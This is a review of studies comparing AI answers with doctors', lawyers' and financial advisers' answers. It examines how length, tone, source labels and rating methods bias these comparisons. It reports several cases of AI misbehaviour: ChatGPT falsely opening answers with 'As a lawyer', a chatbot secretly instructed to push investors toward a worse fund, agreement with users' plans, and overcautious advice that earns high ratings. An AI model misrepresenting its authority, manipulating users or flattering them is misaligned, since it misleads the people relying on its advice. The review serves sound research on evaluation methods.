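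All the raters judged written text, so they missed the tone of voice and body language through which doctors also express empathy. None of them was the patient who had asked the question. Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated methods, usually a single question. The one study that used a validated questionnaire found AI ahead by 0.15, the smallest lead among the studies that favored AI.

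Length also affects ratings of empathy, since a short answer has less room to express sympathy. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers asked ChatGPT for both full and brief answers to questions about plastic surgery. Raters found the full answers significantly more empathetic than the clinicians' answers. The brief ones also scored higher than the clinicians', but that difference could have been due to chance.

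### What clinicians say about newer models

Nearly all of the reviewed studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, with Reddit replies from accounts marked as doctors'. Assessors rated how well each answer met ten standards. More than 90% of ratings were favourable on nine standards for Gemini and on seven for GPT-5, while at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable on nine standards for the doctors' replies. One standard was recognising uncertainty, and the assessors rated the AI answers higher on it than the doctors' replies, though fewer than 90% of GPT-5's ratings on it were favourable.

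In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians why they preferred one AI answer to another. MedArena is a website where clinicians type in a medical question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and pick the better one. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 choices. The raters have the advantage of being experts who wrote the questions themselves, but the site compares AI models only with each other, and the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025.

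Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of their choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The rest included clarity, layout and the use of references. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that clarity also came ahead of accuracy, but in their results accuracy is the second most common reason. One clinician wanted less detail, calling an answer "a bit unwieldy" and asking for a brief one. Clinicians could care a lot about accuracy and still cite it less often than detail, because when both answers are correct they have to choose on some other ground.

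The researchers had a language model sort the reasons into five categories, none of which was confidence, so a comment praising a decisive answer would have gone into one of the others. People may also be unaware that an assured tone swayed them, so asking for their reasons can't rule out that effect. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that clinicians may favour answers that are persuasive but wrong.

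The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. After the researchers adjusted for formatting and for which models wrote the answers, length no longer significantly predicted the choice, but bold text did. They conclude that length contributes little to how clinicians judge a model, which may be too strong. If a model wins partly because it writes longer answers, adjusting for the model can count that advantage as general ability instead of an effect of length.

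Two answers of typical length total roughly 1,300 words and take over five minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but half of the clinicians' evaluations took 55 seconds or less. Many clinicians must have skimmed, unless they did much of their reading while the answers were still appearing on the screen. Bold text helps a reader who skims, and such a reader can easily miss a mistake in the fourth paragraph. Even expert ratings may therefore depend heavily on how complete an answer looks.

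### Whether people make better decisions

Patients need answers that lead them to the right decision, and none of these ratings measures whether an answer does that. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, then said what condition might be responsible and what they would do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use any source they liked.

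When the researchers gave the situations directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. They did worse than the chatbots alone partly because they left out important details when describing the situations.

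In the rating studies, by contrast, the question is already written and the rater only has to read the answer. A rater might reasonably give full marks to a thorough answer that lists six possible causes, but someone who is ill might pick the wrong one. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details than the 2024 models that Bean and colleagues tested, but even a very high win rate over doctors' answers wouldn't show this.

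### Questions to ask of a comparison

- Where did the human answers come from? A win over unpaid strangers on a forum is weak evidence about doctors who know the patient and have the records.
- How long were the answers on each side? Equal averages can hide unequal pairs, so look for the win rate among pairs of similar length.
- Who checked the accuracy of the answers? The graders should have marked both sides, without knowing which answers came from AI.
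- Who did the rating, and could they guess the source? Patients, lay raters, doctors and the study's own authors may each prefer different things.
- Did the study measure a choice, a score or a decision? If it reports only that people said they would follow the advice, it hasn't shown that the advice would have helped them.

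## Reading the comparisons of AI and lawyers' answers to legal questions

In several of the health studies, the chatbots' answers were much longer than the doctors', which could explain a large part of the preference for them. Length is less of a problem in two studies of legal answers. In one, the lawyers' answers were longer, and in the other, the researchers limited the length of the AI answers. People preferred the AI answers in both. But neither study scored the answers for legal accuracy, and the studies that did had more mixed results.

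### How willing people are to act on legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. The experiments used 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit forum for legal advice. Three lawyers wrote short answers, each in their own field, and ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, answered the same questions.

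In the first two experiments, each person read 18 answers, nine from the lawyers and nine from ChatGPT. After each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

| | People | ChatGPT | Lawyers | Effect size (d_z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |
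| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 |

The effect size d_z is the average gap between the two ratings, divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. If the gaps followed a bell curve, a d_z of 0.55 would mean that about seven in ten people rated ChatGPT's advice higher on average, and a d_z of 0.37 would mean that nearly two thirds did. The preference was fairly common but mild, with a gap of half a point or less on a nine-point scale. People were quite willing to act on either kind of advice.

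When people knew the source, the gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance. This group rated the lawyers' answers higher than the group that didn't know the source, much as labelling answers as a doctor's raised trust in some of the medical answers that Shekar and colleagues tested. But the evidence that showing the source changed people's preferences is weak, because the difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance.

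In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell the lawyers' answers from ChatGPT's. Given one of each, they would have ranked the lawyer's answer as more likely to be a lawyer's 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so hiding the source worked reasonably well. However, three of the 18 ChatGPT answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". Schneiders and colleagues removed these phrases for the third experiment, but people in the first two had read them. The false suggestion that a lawyer had written these answers may have raised ChatGPT's ratings a little.

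### What the answers told people to do

One person asked about a fence they were putting up. Their neighbour disliked the colour, and the council had refused planning permission and told them to use plain timber instead of metal. ChatGPT advised them to comply, ask about alternatives and consult a specialist lawyer. The human lawyer explained that a fence doesn't need planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which limit its height but not its material or colour. Stricter rules may apply if the property is a listed building or is in a conservation area or national park, and anyone who breaks them may have to take the fence down.

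Somebody who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. The answer mentions conservation areas in passing, but doesn't explain that the outcome may depend on whether the property is in one. It also cites section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. Few lay readers would notice that this is an odd authority for refusing a garden fence, since the section deals with agreements between developers and councils.

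The lawyer's answer depends on a fact the person left out, and such omissions are probably common. In a small experiment in *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates read about real civil cases and then described them from memory, as if asking for legal advice. Law students included 86.6% of the details experts considered important, and the other students 68.1%. A good answer to a lay person's question will often have to say how it depends on missing facts, but a rater who wants a verdict may take this for evasion.

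Even so, people could reasonably feel more confident acting on ChatGPT's advice about the fence. Following it means obeying the council, which carries no risk of a fine, whereas anyone relying on the lawyer's answer has to work out which rules apply and perhaps defy an official decision. Schneiders and colleagues' question partly measures how safe and simple the recommended action is, so overcautious advice can score well. The average ratings don't show which fence answer people preferred.

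Another pair of answers comes closer to a contrast between confidence and doubt. One person asked about a ticket their father had received under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", although no UK Act has that name. ChatGPT repeated the name and stated that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer wrote "I presume" and suggested a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which the father might have broken a local traffic order. The lawyer's hedge alerts the reader to a real problem with the question that ChatGPT's answer hides.

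Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the answers were accurate. They considered accuracy irrelevant to their research questions, but recommend that legal experts assess it in future. Until someone does, we can't tell from the study how often people preferred the worse advice.

Scores labelled "accuracy" don't always measure whether an answer is correct. In *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025), 100 users scored the accuracy of answers from four AI systems without knowing which system wrote which answer. A user who believed ChatGPT's answer about the fence would presumably have scored it highly, so these scores are closer to a measure of trust.

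### Shorter answers that won

In the UK study, the lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and ChatGPT's averaged 124. The researchers had also cut passages in which the property lawyer restated the facts. A preference for longer answers therefore can't explain ChatGPT's lead in this study.

Length could still matter when other things are equal. A longer version of a ChatGPT answer might have scored higher, and because people saw only one answer at a time, they couldn't compare a short answer with a longer one. It also matters what the extra words add. One tenant's landlord had said a dog was fine, then later threatened eviction over it. The lawyer's answer is mostly about whether a spoken promise can change a written lease, and doesn't tell the tenant what to do next. ChatGPT's shorter answer covers the legal issue in less depth but suggests getting legal advice or help from a housing charity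 if negotiations fail, so it may well feel more complete to a tenant.

ChatGPT's answers were also harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues used a readability score called Lix, which adds the average number of words in a sentence to the percentage of words longer than six letters. ChatGPT's answers averaged 72 and the lawyers' averaged 57. A score of 60 already counts as very difficult. The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also write that lawyers tend to hedge while language models often sound too sure, but they didn't measure hedging or its effect on the ratings.

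### When law professors are the judges

Law professors should be harder to impress with official-sounding language. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 US law schools. The professors wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could consult the course textbook.

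Finally, the professors compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and picked the one they would rather give a student. They could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm learning. They made 2,918 comparisons, some between the two AI systems.

Judges preferred the AI answer in 75.33% of comparisons with professors' answers. Each of the 16 judges chose AI at least 56% of the time. The preference was similar for questions about cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes and policy. The professors who wrote answers had win rates against AI ranging from about 3% to 51%.

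AI answers were also flagged as harmful less often, at an average rate of 3.53% compared with 12.06% for the professors' answers. Without one professor whose rate was nearly 40%, the average for the other 15 would still be roughly 10%.

Salinas and colleagues told the AI systems to write between 50 and 108 words, ideally about 90, and at most 155 if the question needed it. They based these limits on sample answers that the professors had written to their own questions. The limits may not exactly match the lengths of the answers in the comparison, which the professors wrote later to other people's questions.

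Length still made a difference, and it was the only one of the seven surface features tested that had a significant positive link to winning. The researchers used a regression, which estimates how each feature relates to winning when the others stay the same. They estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, but otherwise equal, would win about 65% of the time.

Confident tone had no clear link with winning. Even at the top of the estimate's 95% confidence interval, an answer one standard deviation more confident would win only about 54% of the time. This is evidence against the professors being swayed by confidence, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers measured tone from the wording alone, and "No, the offer has expired" can sound very sure without a booster such as "definitely". Answers that were easier to read won less often, which fits the UK result, although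 a legal answer may score as hard to read because it uses the correct terms.

The seven features together predicted a smaller lead for AI than it had in the professors' choices. Salinas and colleagues conclude that content probably explains part of the difference. That seems likely, but features they didn't measure, such as how smoothly an answer reads, could also contribute.

### Were the professors recognising quality?

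The professors knew contract law, rarely flagged the AI answers as harmful, and preferred them on every type of question, so quality probably explains at least part of their preference. It is less certain how much better the AI answers were than what a professor could write, because the professors worked under conditions that favored a fast writer.

The professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. The win rates barely changed when the researchers left out the 14 of 153 answers written by professors who didn't teach the topic or had needed to look something up, so unfamiliar topics don't explain the result. But a professor who knows the topic well may leave out an exception when writing in a hurry.

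Other human experts seem to have lost marks in the same way. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), human-written legal summaries received the lowest scores. Evaluators complained that some were too brief, and mistook some for AI output because they lacked depth. The paper suggests that the expert may have written less because it was only an exercise, or that the evaluators may have expected more after reading detailed AI summaries first.

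The professors and the AI systems also received different instructions. The professors read that it was "ok for an answer to reflect uncertainty", while the AI systems were prompted to be brief and direct. If the AI answers did sound more certain, some of the difference may have come from the prompts.

The judging was also quick, with each comparison taking about 45 seconds in trial runs, roughly the time it takes to read two 90-word answers. At that speed, a contracts professor could easily miss a small misstatement of a case they seldom teach, though they would know without looking it up whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. The instructions asked judges to consider accuracy, clarity and usefulness for teaching before making an overall judgment. An answer with a minor error could therefore beat a correct one that was too terse to help a student.

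Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, because judges who saw the same pair often agreed. But some agreement is inevitable when everybody tends to pick the AI answer. Two judges who each chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time, regardless of content, would agree on about 63% of pairs. The professors agreed on about 65% for doctrine and hypothetical disputes, 68% for cases and statutes, and 77% for policy, so their agreement was well above 63% only for policy. The researchers used a lower benchmark, the minimum agreement possible given the win rates, which any result would have met.

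The judges tended to favour answers from the same professors, which is better evidence that they shared a standard. But that standard could include a preference for fuller answers, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of length.

The professors were probably also co-authors, like the raters in the Ayers study. Apart from the Stanford team, the paper lists 16 authors from 14 law schools, which matches the number of participants and their schools. It's hard to say which way this would bias them, since choosing the AI's answer meant rejecting a colleague's. The researchers had invited 60 professors who taught from the same textbook, and those who took part were more likely than the rest to work at a top-ranked school.

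The study supports the claim that experts preferred AI's short answers for students to those their colleagues wrote quickly. Stanford Law School titled its announcement *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, which is a much broader claim.

### Studies that score legal accuracy

In *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, Ouellette, Motomura and colleagues gave three AI tools a patent law textbook, asked each tool 185 student questions about it, and graded the answers themselves, one by one.

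| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful for learning | 26% | 14% | 31% |
| Incomplete or with minor errors | 25% | 31% | 32% |

Salinas and colleagues found a harmful rate of only 3.64% for NotebookLM, lower than in Ouellette and colleagues' earlier study. Much of the drop could be real, because the tool had changed by then and contract law may be easier than patent law. But the method may also have lowered the rate. Judges in the later study only had to choose the better answer, and flagging was optional, whereas the professors who graded answers in the earlier study had to decide whether each one was acceptable. Ouellette and colleagues didn't grade any human answers, so their results can't show whether a professor would have done better.

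Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 study of legal research, scored AI and human answers for accuracy. Law firms supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers. Three legal AI products, ChatGPT and lawyers from a US firm answered them. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI, which is a much fairer test of lawyers than three minutes without research. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing its source.

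The AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi, one of the companies whose products took part. Accuracy made up half of the overall score, and citing good legal sources made up most of the rest. Overall, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%.

This is the best evidence here that AI answers can be more accurate than lawyers', but the accuracy score also rewarded completeness. An answer with a correct conclusion could lose one of its three points for leaving out part of the reference answer. Vals AI acknowledges that this may have lowered the lawyers' scores, because they tended to write shorter and more direct answers. The lawyers also received fewer zeros, the score for a wrong or missing answer, although technical failures caused some of the AI products' zeros.

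Omissions can be serious in legal answers. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, has authority over nonprofits and trade associations. It generally doesn't, except for some activities that bring financial benefits to members. The lawyers didn't properly explain the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. A trade association that read only the general rule might wrongly think itself exempt, so a rater would have been right to prefer the fuller answer.

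The lawyers did better on a question about the sale of investments through an unlicensed broker. They understood from context that it concerned securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right law. A thorough answer about real estate brokers could easily persuade a reader who didn't know that different rules apply to securities brokers.

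The study warrants some caution because Vals AI has business dealings with at least one of the companies involved and let companies withdraw their products before publication. The reported margins also don't appear to match the total scores, and the report doesn't explain why. It reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of questions by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they led by an average of 9. That implies an overall lead for AI of about 21 points, but the total scores differ by only 5 to 9 points.

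Because expert marking is slow and AI models change quickly, Salinas and colleagues used an AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge to cover newer models. It matched the professors' majority choices about as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked every AI model above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. But a judge that reproduces the professors' choices will also reproduce any preference they had for longer answers.

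AI judges can also miss legal mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models took a written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o marked the answers and gave high scores for legal reasoning and the use of legal provisions, even though it had been given the correct analysis. Human examiners found many legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o had largely overlooked. GPT-4o is an older model than Maverick and was marking a longer task, so the result doesn't show that Maverick made the same mistakes. But an AI judge's agreement with people's preferences doesn't prove that it can recognise correct law.

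A study can also record preference and legal quality separately. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a legal AI model, reports an evaluation on 2,009 legal tasks and about 1,000 general ones. Experts chose between two anonymous AI answers, and the answers were also assessed for legal soundness, completeness and relevance. The model's developer ran the evaluation, which included no lawyers' answers. Adding them to the same design would show how often experts prefer an answer they consider less sound.

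## Reading the studies of AI advice about money

There is less evidence about money than about health or law, and few studies compare AI with licensed financial advisers. Most of the experiments use members of the public as the human advisers, or have no human advisers. But some financial choices are easier to grade than medical or legal answers, because one fund can leave an investor better off than another whatever the market does. A few studies have therefore measured both what people thought of the advice and how well they chose after receiving it.

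### A large preference that didn't change decisions

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Of the 572 participants, 144 first discussed the choice with ChatGPT by text, 150 discussed it with another participant, and a third group decided alone. The rest acted as the human advisers.

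| | AI adviser | Human adviser | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Quality of the advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| Words the adviser wrote | 525 | 64.5 | |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | |

The effect size d is the gap in standard deviations, so people rated the AI nearly one standard deviation more trustworthy. But the two groups gave similar amounts, and those who decided alone gave £30.4 on average. The differences in donations could all be due to chance. A modest effect is still possible, since the figures are compatible with AI advice lowering the average donation by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

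The decisions may have been so similar because the advisers suggested similar amounts. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. If two advisers recommend the same thing, we can't tell from people's decisions which one they trusted more.

The human advisers were also easy to beat. They were untrained lay people with nothing to gain from advising well, and they wrote about an eighth as much as ChatGPT. ChatGPT more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. It also endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, so people may have been rewarding agreement. The researchers told people which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed it. ChatGPT still led on trust and persuasiveness when the researchers excluded people who didn't believe what they were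 told. The AI label may not have helped ChatGPT, since MIT Sloan describes research in which people rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones when asked in the abstract.

There is no correct way to split a prize with a charity, so nobody can say whether the AI deserved its higher ratings. The researchers also didn't vary how confident the advisers sounded.

### When people preferred a human style

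Another experiment found the opposite preference. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 US adults advice on situations such as credit card debt and travel insurance. Each piece of advice came in three versions, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum, with the same facts, figures and recommendation.

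People rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Those who saw no label naming the source of the advice still rated the planner's style higher on eight measures, including trust (by 0.29) and willingness to follow the advice (by 0.33). The two styles scored about the same for acknowledging risks, so there is no sign that people preferred the planner's style because it hid them.

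No planner wrote the advice, so the result doesn't show that people prefer human planners to AI. ChatGPT, told to act as a "neutral AI financial assistant", wrote the AI versions, and the researchers then wrote the other versions by hand. A chatbot could presumably imitate the planner's style if asked. The styles also differed in voice, structure and reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. The researchers' other paper, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), reports on the same 285 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

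### An adviser people liked more and chose worse with

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues tested whether people like the AI advisers that help them choose well. They recruited 64 people at a university and had usable data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short story that implied three investment preferences without listing them. One investor, for example, was cautious and wanted steady dividends.

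A chatbot running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, interviewed the participant about these preferences and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. The participant then ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had scored every stock from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's preferences it met, which gave the researchers a correct order.

They compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rho. Rho is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and averages about 0 for random guesses. With four stocks, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers rho to 0.8.

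About half the participants tried two advisers with different personalities. The researchers prompted one to be extroverted, agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness and anxiety, and the other to be the opposite on all five traits. The p-value in the table is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
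|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking (rho) | 0.12 | 0.26 | not reported |
| Emotional trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.600 |
| Emotional trust, where both advisers had understood the preferences | 5.24 | 4.71 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 0.179 |
| Willing to use the adviser, from 1 to 7 | 5.46 | 4.88 | 0.005 |

According to the abstract, people were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and trusted it more, even though it gave worse advice. The evidence on satisfaction and trust is weaker than this suggests. The satisfaction gap could be due to chance, and the trust gap was statistically significant only where both advisers had correctly identified most of the investor's preferences. With seven ratings each tested in two ways, getting one p-value of 0.034 by chance would not be very surprising. The evidence that people were more willing to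 use the extroverted adviser is stronger.

It is also uncertain whether the extroverted adviser gave worse advice. The averages of two sets of 30 random rankings of four stocks would differ by at least 0.14 about a third of the time. The study raises the possibility that people prefer a worse adviser, but it is too small to establish that they do.

Even a clear preference for the extroverted adviser wouldn't show that confidence was the reason. Seven of the 31 people in this part of the study described that adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. The extroverted adviser used fewer words expressing uncertainty, but it also used more positive words and tended to overlook serious drawbacks of the stocks, so people may have liked its cheerfulness or its favorable picture of the stocks.

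The other participants compared an adviser that had a summary of the investor's preferences with one that didn't. The average match between their rankings and the expert's was 0.31 with the personalised adviser and 0.11 with the other. The match rose to 0.48 when the personalised adviser had the preferences right, but fell to −0.23, worse than guessing, when it had them wrong.

Yet people's ratings of the two advisers differed significantly on only one of seven measures, which was whether the adviser provided the financial knowledge they needed. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people can't consistently tell good advisers from bad ones. That may be right, but only 29 people made this comparison, and they rated the personalised adviser slightly higher on five of the seven measures. A larger study might find a weak link between ratings and quality.

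### A fund choice with a right answer

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 3,700 participants and a choice that had one right answer. Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. Investors' real payment depended on how much they ended up with.

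Somebody investing 50 units with A buys 48 units of the fund and keeps 91% of its final value. If the index didn't move, that would leave 43.68 units. With B, they would buy 44 units and keep 97%, leaving 42.68, so A is better. For somebody investing 100 units, A leaves 89.18 and B leaves 91.18, so B is better. B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. Market movements multiply both figures equally, so they don't change which provider is better.

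Some investors chatted with an AI adviser running on GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to promote a randomly chosen provider. The investors didn't know about this instruction. Others chatted with a human who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
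|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Member of the public | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The figures for financial advisers are less certain because the advisers reported their own profession and only 200 investors talked to one. Professionals seem to come closer to the AI's persuasiveness than lay people do.

Investors rated their satisfaction with the AI's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. This difference is statistically significant, so the ratings did reflect the quality of the advice. But satisfaction fell by only a third of a point, while the share of good choices fell by 53 percentage points.

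The AI promoted the worse provider because the researchers told it to. When they asked the same model which provider was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when a chatbot argues well for the wrong option, not how often chatbots give bad advice.

There is little sign that confidence made the AI more persuasive. The human advisers used more confident, high-status language than the AI did, according to software that scores messages by the words in them. Within the conversations, such language was at most weakly linked to successful persuasion. But counting words can miss confidence that comes from a clear argument, so this evidence is only suggestive.

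### Judging advice without one right answer

Most financial questions are less clear-cut than this choice of provider, so researchers have to decide what counts as good advice. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine AI models recommended portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Over 20 years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 under the most cautious AI's recommendations and £230,700 under the average human's. Including a typical 1% annual fee would cut the human figure to about £190,300, removing almost all of the professionals' advantage over that AI.

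Another approach is to simulate what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), economists had 1,000 adults write their own questions to AI models, then compared the advice with a model of good financial planning. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the AI encouraged people to save and diversify, but told those who lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply even when they had savings. These studies help us judge AI advice, but they don't show whether people prefer it.

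### Choosing between ratings and decisions

Developers need ratings to find out what preference training will reward, because a reward model is trained on people's choices between answers, not on what happens to their savings. Testing whether the advice helps people requires observing their decisions, preferably ones with a known right answer.

A study that collects only ratings can make harmful advice look acceptable. Suppose Greubel and colleagues had tested only the chatbot that promoted the worse provider and asked only about satisfaction. Its average rating of 3.75 out of 5 would have looked reasonably good, although about 66% of investors chose the worse provider, compared with 36% of those without advice. The misled investors may have been even more satisfied than that average, since those who recognized that the advice was bad probably rated it lower. Greubel and colleagues suggest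 that firms could investigate when satisfaction is unusually low, but 3.75 might not seem low enough to prompt an investigation.

Asking people whether they would follow the advice doesn't solve the problem. Kapadia and colleagues sensibly asked separately about trust and about comfort with following the advice, because someone can trust an adviser and still do something else. Trust was the strongest predictor of comfort with following the advice. But people answered both questions in the same sitting, about a fictional person's finances and with no money at stake, so the link is weak evidence of what they would do with their own savings.

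People's decisions can also be a misleading measure of how good advice is. An adviser who changes many people's minds may be leading them to the wrong choice, while people who don't change their minds may have already planned to do what the adviser recommended. A better study would randomly give people good or bad advice, pay them according to their choice, ask for ratings before they learn the outcome, and report the ratings of good and bad advice separately. If bad advice lowers an adviser's rating by only a third of a point, a longer or friendlier answer might easily make up the difference, and a model trained on those ratings could learn to write longer, friendlier answers instead of giving good advice.

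## Checking what raters were told about who wrote the answer

Some of the studies above hid the source of each answer, while others told people whether it came from an AI. That choice can change the result. In Schneiders and colleagues' legal study, ChatGPT's lead over the lawyers almost disappeared once people knew the source. In Shekar and colleagues' medical study, participants trusted some AI answers more when they were attributed to a doctor.

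To measure the effect of an author label, researchers show everyone the same text and vary only who they say wrote it. With answer B from the antibiotics example, they would tell one random group that a doctor wrote it, another that an AI did, and a third that a doctor and an AI wrote it together. Because the text is identical, any difference in average ratings beyond chance must come from the label. Comparing a doctor's answer with a chatbot's, each under its true label, can't separate the label's effect from the text's because both change at once.

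### Identical medical advice under three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde used this design in two experiments in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024). Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked a question on a digital health platform and received one reply. The topics were quitting smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to escape). ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a doctor had edited them, so only the "human + AI" label, of the three, was accurate.

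In the first experiment, 1,050 people from about 60 countries rated the replies on seven-point scales. Those who saw the human label rated the advice as more empathetic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than those who saw the AI label. These effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The label had no clear effect on how easy people found the advice to understand, so those who saw the AI label weren't just rating the advice lower on everything.

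People rated advice labeled as coming from a doctor and an AI ("human + AI") about the same as AI advice, and they rated advice with the human label higher by similar margins (0.26 for empathy and 0.29 for reliability). The wording of the combined label may be partly responsible, because in the second experiment it described an AI-supported chatbot whose replies a doctor had revised and supplemented, which makes the doctor sound like an assistant. Reis and colleagues mention other research in which people trusted a human and an AI together more when they were assured that the human would make the decisions.

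The second experiment repeated the first with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and also asked whether they would follow the advice. It found the same pattern. People were less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations for both AI labels. That is slightly larger than most of the effects on empathy and reliability, and more worrying, because the advice was medically sound and people who ignored it could miss its benefits.

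At the end, people could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. About 19% did so in both the human-label and AI-label groups, and 23% did in the "human + AI" group. These differences could all be due to chance. So people who distrusted the AI advice a little were still curious about the tool, although with 410 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points.

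### Separating the text from the label

Reis and colleagues used a single text for each question, so they couldn't compare the effect of the label with the effect of the writing. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared both, using 65 of the questions from the Ayers study. Each of 1,454 US participants read one question with either the chatbot's or the doctor's answer, and was told, truthfully or not, that a chatbot or a doctor had written it. They rated the answer from 1 to 5.

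| Answer | Label | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's | Doctor | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot's | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Doctor's | Doctor | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Doctor's | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Empathy ratings were about one point higher for the chatbot's text than for the doctor's, and about 0.3 points higher when an answer was labelled as a doctor's. There was no sign that the label mattered more for one text than the other, so the two effects roughly add up. This explains how people can prefer AI answers and still rate them lower when they are labelled as AI. When both answers carry the same label, or none, the chatbot's leads by about one point. When both are labelled correctly, its lead shrinks to 0.72 points.

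The label affected trust ratings the most. The chatbot's text raised trust by 0.82 points and the doctor label raised it by 0.36, so true labels cut the chatbot's lead nearly in half. For quality ratings, the label's effect was only about a fifth as large as the text's. Disclosure will therefore have a bigger effect in studies where people rate trust than in those where they rate the quality of the information.

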